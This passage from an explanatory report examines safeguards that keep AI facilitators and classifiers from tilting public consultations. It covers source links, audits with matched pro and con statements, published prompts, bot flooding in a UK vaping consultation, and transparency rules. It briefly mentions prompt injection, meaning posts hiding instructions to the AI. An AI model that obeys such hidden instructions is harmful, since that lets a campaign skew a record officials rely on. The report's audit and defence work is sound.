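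Whether such a change is an improvement depends partly on what the discussion is for. Leaving out a divisive reason may count as success if the aim is a statement that most people can accept, but it is a failure if the aim is to inform a decision. The two sides are closer on this than they first appear. Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine cannot finish by reporting that people's positions are irreconcilable. Tessler and colleagues say that such a system could produce a statement of what a group agrees and disagrees on, as an agenda for further discussion. Organisers could ask for that statement and check whether the participants recognise their disagreement in it.

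The question of who controls the system is harder to settle, especially when the subject is AI. Palomo Hernández argues that research on a socially useful machine could make people less worried about AI and less inclined to demand regulation, which would suit Google. He notes that the designers wrote the examples a model used to generate the discussion questions, then removed questions they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. The examples covered horoscopes and corporate taxes, and he suggests they could have covered the regulation of large technology companies. This shows a motive and an opportunity to shape the agenda, but it isn't evidence that the machine's statements favour Google. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that groups could use the machine on their own questions.

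Human facilitators have employers with interests too, and Spada and Vreeland warn that interest groups could capture a process by influencing its moderators. Influencing the moderators of 100 groups would mean recruiting or pressuring dozens of people, any of whom might tell a journalist. If a single model moderated all the groups, one person with access to its instructions could influence them by adding a sentence. Publishing the software makes such interference easier to detect. Enríquez and colleagues give the example of Pol.is, which groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments. Its code is open source, so outsiders can check how it identifies consensus. A consultation that sends its posts to a company's private language model can publish its own instructions, but not the training that determines how the model follows them.

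## What safeguards would keep an AI facilitator from steering a consultation?

A safeguard may catch one kind of error and miss another. For example, if every entry in an argument record links to the post behind it, a reader can spot a con that the software attached to the wrong idea, but not a con that it left out. The table matches the main safeguards to the failures they address. "Untested" means that no known study has compared consultations with and without the safeguard.

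| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Links from each label to the original words | Wrong labels, wrong links, invented claims | In use, effect on tilt untested |
| Public list of unlabelled contributions | Dropped contributions | Proposed |
| Participants' right to correct labels | Misread contributions | Similar steps in use, one tested |
| People draft categories before seeing the machine's | Missing categories, anchoring | Anchoring measured, remedy untested |
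| Several classifiers, with disagreements shown | One model's random errors | Partly tested |
| Matched-statement audit | Unequal recall | Proposed, though a related test exists |
| Published prompts, versions and change logs | Hidden instructions, unannounced changes | In use, effect on tilt untested |
| Labelling kept apart from prompting | Labelling errors that spread into the discussion | Proposed |
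| Operator with no stake in the result | Self-serving tilt | Proposed |

### Checking what is in the record and what is missing

Links to the original words let anyone check whether a participant wrote what the record attributes to them. Leam (2026) reports that in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways. In one, a customised GPT-4 had to supply a quotation with every code (a short label for a passage). It produced 713 codes, which the researchers could check against the quotations before building 12 themes from them. A statistical topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, gave 14 rough topics with no quotations to check them against.

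The model sometimes produced spurious output or ignored its instructions. The researchers could use the quotations to find such errors, but Leam does not report how many they found.

A discussion classifier can provide these links with almost no extra work, because it starts from the posts. Summaries are harder to link, since one sentence may draw on dozens of contributions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes removing a contribution, generating the sentence again, and checking whether it changes. This is better evidence of influence than a similarity score, because two texts can resemble each other by coincidence. The paper describes this design without testing it, and estimates that a deliberation with 5,000 participants would need about three and a half hours of processing to trace the sources, four hours of a facilitator's time, and $80 in computing for the whole system.

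Participants could also use the links to check where the AI placed their own posts. That would reveal an omission, but only to people who looked. Publishing the links may also make people less candid about sensitive subjects if readers can trace a sentence back to them.

Organisers can find omissions without relying on participants by publishing a list of everything the software left unlabelled. Few people will read the whole list, because most of it will be greetings, jokes and complaints about the website. But a reviewer who samples it is much more likely to find a missing proposal than one who samples the whole consultation.

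Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 posts and the software leaves 1,000 unlabelled, including 20 that call for a ban on training large AI models. A reviewer who reads 150 random posts from the whole consultation has a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Reading 150 random posts from the unlabelled list raises the chance to 96%.

A list of unlabelled posts wouldn't reveal when the software had labelled only part of a post. For example, it might record a proposal for a temporary licence as a proposal for a licence. Highlighting the unused words in each post would reveal the omission. Neither the list nor the highlighting would show that the software had wrongly merged two ideas, such as registration and licensing, because the posts would still have labels. A reviewer would have to open the merged entry and read the posts under it.

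### Letting participants correct their own entries

Participants know what they meant, so they can often correct a mistaken label that a reviewer would accept. The best evidence that such feedback changes the result comes from the Habermas Machine's critique round, although participants there criticised a group statement rather than labels on their own words.

Some organisers already let people respond to an AI's analysis of their conversation. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that records small groups through participants' phones, transcribes the conversations, and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so that participants can challenge and refine the analysis. The company reports almost 3,000 projects in two years, which shows that the method is practical but not that it makes the record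 more accurate.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* sets out rules for challenges. Each participant could challenge three passages per round, and people from under-represented groups could challenge up to five. Organisers would aim to answer within four hours and would log every decision. If 20% of active participants demanded it, the group would have to reconsider an output.

That threshold wouldn't protect small minorities. In the paper's example, 12 of 200 participants want better access for disabled people. Those 12 make up 6% of the group, so they would need at least 28 others to join them. Individual challenges would help them more, and in the example a single participant gets the wording changed.

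Letting people correct labels can also create a tilt if one side corrects more of its errors than the other. Suppose the software misreads 100 posts on each side of the licensing question. If supporters correct 40 of theirs and opponents correct only 10, 60 errors remain among supporters' posts and 90 among opponents' posts.

The system could reduce this problem by asking people to check the label as soon as they submit a post: "We recorded this as a con of licensing. Is that right?" Nearly everyone would see the question, though some would accept a wrong label because it was already on the screen. Organisers should probably let people relabel only their own posts, since a coordinated group could otherwise relabel its opponents' arguments.

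### Who writes the categories

Reviewers who see a machine's labels tend to stay close to them, so two officials could read a random sample of posts, each write a list of options and arguments, and save it before opening the software's list. They would then combine all the lists and remove only the true duplicates.

In the blind comparison of the British government's CAT, combining the lists would have restored the 41 themes that people found and CAT missed, while keeping any real themes that only CAT found. The combined list would be longer, and making it would take several hours of reading. It would still miss a rare option that neither CAT nor the people reading the sample picked up.

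Somebody also has to decide which entries are duplicates. In another of Turobov and Coyle's methods, a script sent each document to a model separately and produced 57 overlapping themes. The researchers needed two more passes to reduce these to nine, using criteria they wrote. They concluded that whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist. In a consultation, organisers could publish both the criteria and the unmerged list, so that supporters of registration could see whether it had been merged into licensing.

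Several classifiers together can miss fewer arguments than one, depending on how organisers combine the results. The table assumes three classifiers that each miss 25% of arguments. In the last column, 15% of arguments are so unusual that all three miss them, and the classifiers' other errors are independent.

| Rule for including an argument | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if all three share some errors |
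|---|---|---|
| One classifier finds it | 25% | 25% |
| At least two of three find it | 16% | 18% |
| Any of the three finds it | 2% | 15% |

A majority vote discards an argument that only one model recognised, which may be the unusual one officials most need to see. It's better to include anything that any model finds and mark the entries on which the models disagree. That adds false entries, but a person can check and delete them. Experts also disagree more about texts that divide the models, so the marks would direct reviewers to the posts that most need a human reading. The last column shows the limit of this approach, which can't recover an argument that every model misses.

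### An audit with matched statements

The safeguards so far help people find individual errors. To learn whether the errors favour one side, an auditor can add arguments for and against an option to a test copy of the discussion and count how many reach the record. The two sets have to match in length and style, or the test would mix up the software's treatment of each side with its treatment of long sentences or difficult vocabulary. For a question about licensing, one pair might be:

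- For: "Licensing would let an inspector catch a dangerous model before anyone can misuse it."
- Against: "Licensing would let an inspector block a harmless model before anyone can use it."

Each argument in a pair has 14 words and nearly the same structure. The auditor writes 60 such pairs, including some phrased as questions, some as stories and some with spelling mistakes. She adds five pairs to each of 12 copies of the discussion, placing them at random because some models neglect the middle of a long text. She adds none to the live consultation, because participants would answer the invented arguments and officials might report them as real opinions.

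A statement survives if its reason appears in the record under the right label and attached to the right idea. If the software merges it with a similar argument, it survives as long as the merged entry still gives that reason. The results might look like this:

| What happened to the statement | Statements for licensing | Statements against licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 54 | 42 |
| Left unlabelled | 3 | 5 |
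| Labelled as an issue | 1 | 8 |
| Attached to another idea | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

Recall is 0.9 for the pros and 0.7 for the cons. The table also shows that the software classified eight objections as issues, so the auditor might first check whether it treats critical questions as requests for information but supportive ones as arguments. After changing the instructions, the auditor should test them on new statements, because the developers might have fitted the changes to the old ones.

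The number of statements needed on each side follows from a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For recall rates of 0.9 and 0.7, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 59.

Smaller differences require many more statements. Detecting a difference between survival rates of 0.9 and 0.8 takes about 200 statements on each side, and between 0.9 and 0.85 nearly 700. Even a clear result is imprecise. If 54 of 60 statements survive on one side and 42 of 60 on the other, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points. That is enough to establish that there is a problem, but the range is too wide to correct the published counts.

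The formula also assumes that each statement is an independent test. If the auditor writes six arguments and has a chatbot paraphrase each one ten times, a model that fails to recognise one version will probably fail on several others. If the results for versions of the same argument had a correlation of 0.3, her 60 statements would provide as much information as about 16 independent ones.

The auditor has to repeat the test after each change to the model or its instructions, and repeated testing produces false alarms. If she tests five options after each of four updates, and the software treats both sides equally every time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 tests will appear to show a tilt. She can check any positive result with a second test on new statements.

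A good result on the matched test also wouldn't prove that the real record is balanced. Suppose the software recognises 95% of plain arguments and 55% of sarcastic ones on either side. The test will find no gap. But if 10% of supporters and 40% of opponents write sarcastically, the software will recognise 91% of supporters' arguments and only 79% of opponents'. To detect this, people have to label a random sample of the real posts without seeing the software's labels, then compare the share of arguments it recognised on each side.

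The same method can test whether the facilitator leaves out options. The auditor adds a different invented proposal, mentioned once, to each copy and counts how many appear in the records.

The British government has run a related test on its theme classifier. *Consult*, the public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the developers created artificial responses with known themes. They found that the software's list represented those themes well, even when the responses contained spelling and grammar errors. The record gives no score and doesn't compare one side of a debate with the other, but it shows that planting known content is feasible. Writing 60 careful pairs might take a few days, and the computing would be cheap.

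### Controlling the model, its prompts and its operator

Organisers need a log that records the exact model, the full instructions and the date of every change, so that they know when to repeat an audit. Turobov and Coyle treat their written instructions as a governance document, and recommend that a named senior official in each department approve how it uses AI for analysis.

The Consult record discloses more than most. It explains each step of the process, and the developers have published the code. But the model's version is listed as "2024-02-01 - API Version". That is the version of the interface Consult used to reach GPT-4o, not of GPT-4o itself, so an outsider couldn't be sure of testing the same model.

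If organisers publish the instructions early, a campaign could write posts designed to make the software list one idea as several. Organisers could instead give the instructions to an independent auditor before the consultation opens and publish them after it closes. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had changed them in between.

Keeping the labelling software separate from the AI facilitator prevents a wrong label from shaping the discussion. If the facilitator can't see that one idea appears to have only seven supporting arguments, it won't ask for more about another idea on that basis. But it also can't fill real gaps. As a compromise, it could ask the same questions about every option in random order.

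Separating the facilitator from the sorting doesn't make it neutral. The AI facilitators in the charity experiment had no record of issues, ideas, pros and cons, yet one charity's share appeared to fall when they took part. Organisers should therefore publish every message the facilitator posts, with a count of how many asked about each option. An auditor could also run the facilitator on two copies of a discussion, with the names of two options swapped in one copy, and check whether its questions change.

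An operator with no stake in the result has less reason to write slanted instructions or ignore an unfavourable audit, but such an operator is hard to find when the consultation is about AI. A government team built Consult, so its record lists no external supplier, but the software relied on a model from OpenAI, a company that rules on AI would affect. Turobov and Coyle hope that governments will eventually run their own models on their own hardware.

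That would reduce the companies' influence but increase the government's, and the government usually has a preferred outcome too. A university or a parliamentary office could run the system instead, though it would still have to use a model somebody else had trained or pay a great deal to train its own. Even a neutral operator could unintentionally publish a tilted record if it skipped the audit.

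### Flooding

All of these safeguards assume that the contributions come from real people. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials classed 90,835 (76%) of the 118,756 responses to a consultation in late 2023 as fraudulent submissions by bots, and analysed the remaining 27,921.

Maani and Gilmore examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that almost all the bot responses concerned one question, about restricting disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) cites the study's finding that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if officials had counted every response, whereas 79.6% of the responses they kept supported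 them.

These bots were easy to catch. Officials looked for answers that nobody filling in the form by hand could have given. Many of the responses were also identical and arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. The health department excluded the bot responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

The department refused to release the technical data, though, so Maani and Gilmore could not check how well its filter worked. They also could not identify who sent the responses, although the consistency suggested a coordinated campaign. The Guardian described the bots as AI, but Maani and Gilmore don't state what technology produced the responses.

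The fake responses contained only ticked boxes, so a discussion classifier would have had nothing to label. The case is therefore direct evidence about counts of support, but only a warning about records of arguments. Consultations do also receive mass-produced text. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported that 26% of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained wording from an industry campaign's template. Copied text is easy to recognise, but a language model could now give every fake participant a different style and a plausible personal story.

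An argument record has some protection against a flood of posts. If the software merges duplicates correctly, 90,000 versions of one objection become a single con. But the flood can still inflate the count beside that con, swamp the list of unlabelled contributions, and lead a facilitator to spend its time on the favoured subject. A post can also contain hidden instructions to the AI, a technique called prompt injection.

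*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes flagging participants who post far faster than average and batches of posts with suspiciously similar wording. The first check would miss 90,000 accounts that each posted once, and the second would also flag real people who used a campaign's template. According to Bot Mutiny, campaigns supplied 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier British consultation on plain tobacco packaging.

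A filter can therefore also remove real contributions. If the health department's method had wrongly removed 1% of genuine responses, it would have excluded about 280 people. Identity checks and puzzles that block bots also put off some real participants, as Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos pointed out. Organisers can limit the harm by publishing the filter's general criteria, keeping the removed posts for an auditor, and letting people appeal. They should group template responses under one entry instead of deleting them, because the people who sent them may sincerely agree with them.

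### Why counts of pros and cons are not votes

Even with every bot removed, the number of pros and cons doesn't show how many people support an option. Suppose 60 people favour licensing and give one reason each, while 40 oppose it and give two each. The record would contain 60 pros and 80 cons, although most participants are in favour. The software can also change these totals by splitting a long sentence in two or merging similar reasons.

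Counting people instead of arguments solves that problem, but it doesn't correct for who takes part. In the vaping consultation, people aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of individual respondents but 8.7% of the population. The South West accounted for 16% of individual respondents from England but only 10.1% of England's population. Consultation Guru says of consultations generally that better analysis of responses can't make up for a skewed set of participants.

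A consultation's record should not show numbers beside the pros and cons. If it does report numbers, it should give the number of separate people behind each entry and how many of them used a template, with a note that they aren't a sample of the public. A government that wants to know how many people support a licence can poll a random sample. The poll can't replace the consultation, because people answering yes or no are unlikely to mention a workable exemption that an engineer has thought of.

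The vaping consultation also shows how officials can separate an argument from its source. All respondents had to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The UK government summarised their views but did not consider them when it decided its policy, because an international treaty requires it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. The government did not ask directly about links to the vaping industry, although its proposals would restrict vapes.

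A consultation on AI could ask about links to AI developers in the same way. Excluding developers' arguments from the decision would be harder to justify, since developers often know things about their systems that nobody else does. Disclosure would at least let readers see when ten apparently separate objections came from people with the same employer.

### What official rules require

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires British central government departments to publish a record for certain algorithmic tools. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) generally excludes models that support broad policymaking, but its examples of tools that require a record include one that summarises consultation submissions for decision-makers.

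The duty has several gaps. It applies to tools that departments are piloting or using, not to tools at an earlier stage of development, and it doesn't bind local councils. An individual civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarise a meeting doesn't need to publish anything. The policy doesn't make clear whether this is also true of an official who pastes a few hundred consultation responses into a chatbot. Departments may also describe a tool more vaguely if details would help people manipulate it or would reveal commercial secrets.

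The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) estimates that most teams need only three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. But enforcement looks weak. Some departments seeking technology funding have to explain how they will meet the requirement, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) states that answering "no" doesn't automatically lead to rejection.

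Consult's record under the standard has entries for the model, its performance, human review, risks and appeals, but none for contributions that the tool left out. According to the performance entry, the AI chose the same themes as a senior adviser for 62% of responses, while two human labellers did so for 70% to 73%. Those figures don't distinguish a missed theme from a wrongly added one.

The developers were clearly concerned about missing relevant responses. According to DSIT, the AI judged responses relevant more readily than people did, which the developers preferred because wrongly rejecting a relevant answer does more harm than accepting an irrelevant one. They also found procedural errors in 29 of 1,200 human labelling tasks, including responses that people had partly or entirely missed. The record lists the need for officials to read and consider all responses appropriately as an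 unresolved legal concern.

According to the record, the tool needs no appeals process because it makes no decisions. Officials can edit its output, but members of the public must follow whatever procedure the department running the consultation has, so a participant whose objection the tool dropped has no special way to restore it. The department could close much of this gap without a new rule by adding two figures to the performance entry: recall for each side of a debate, and the share of responses that received no theme.

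The rules may change. The Government Digital Service analysed in March 2026 how well the published records increase public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's website, mentions recommendations the government was considering for a future update.

Canada relies more on general principles. Slides from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) summarise its guide on generative AI as six principles: fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. An earlier edition of the guide (Government of Canada, 2024) adds that institutions should judge the tools by their potential to help employees, not replace them. None of the six principles is specifically about omission, although a system that dropped one side's arguments would be unfair.

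The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to study this guide and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making before they adopt AI. The directive may not help much here, because software that only sorts responses for officials doesn't make a decision about anyone. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* also lists guidance on disclosing the use of AI. But disclosure can leave out much of what an auditor needs, as it did when ISED named its four models but didn't release the prompts.
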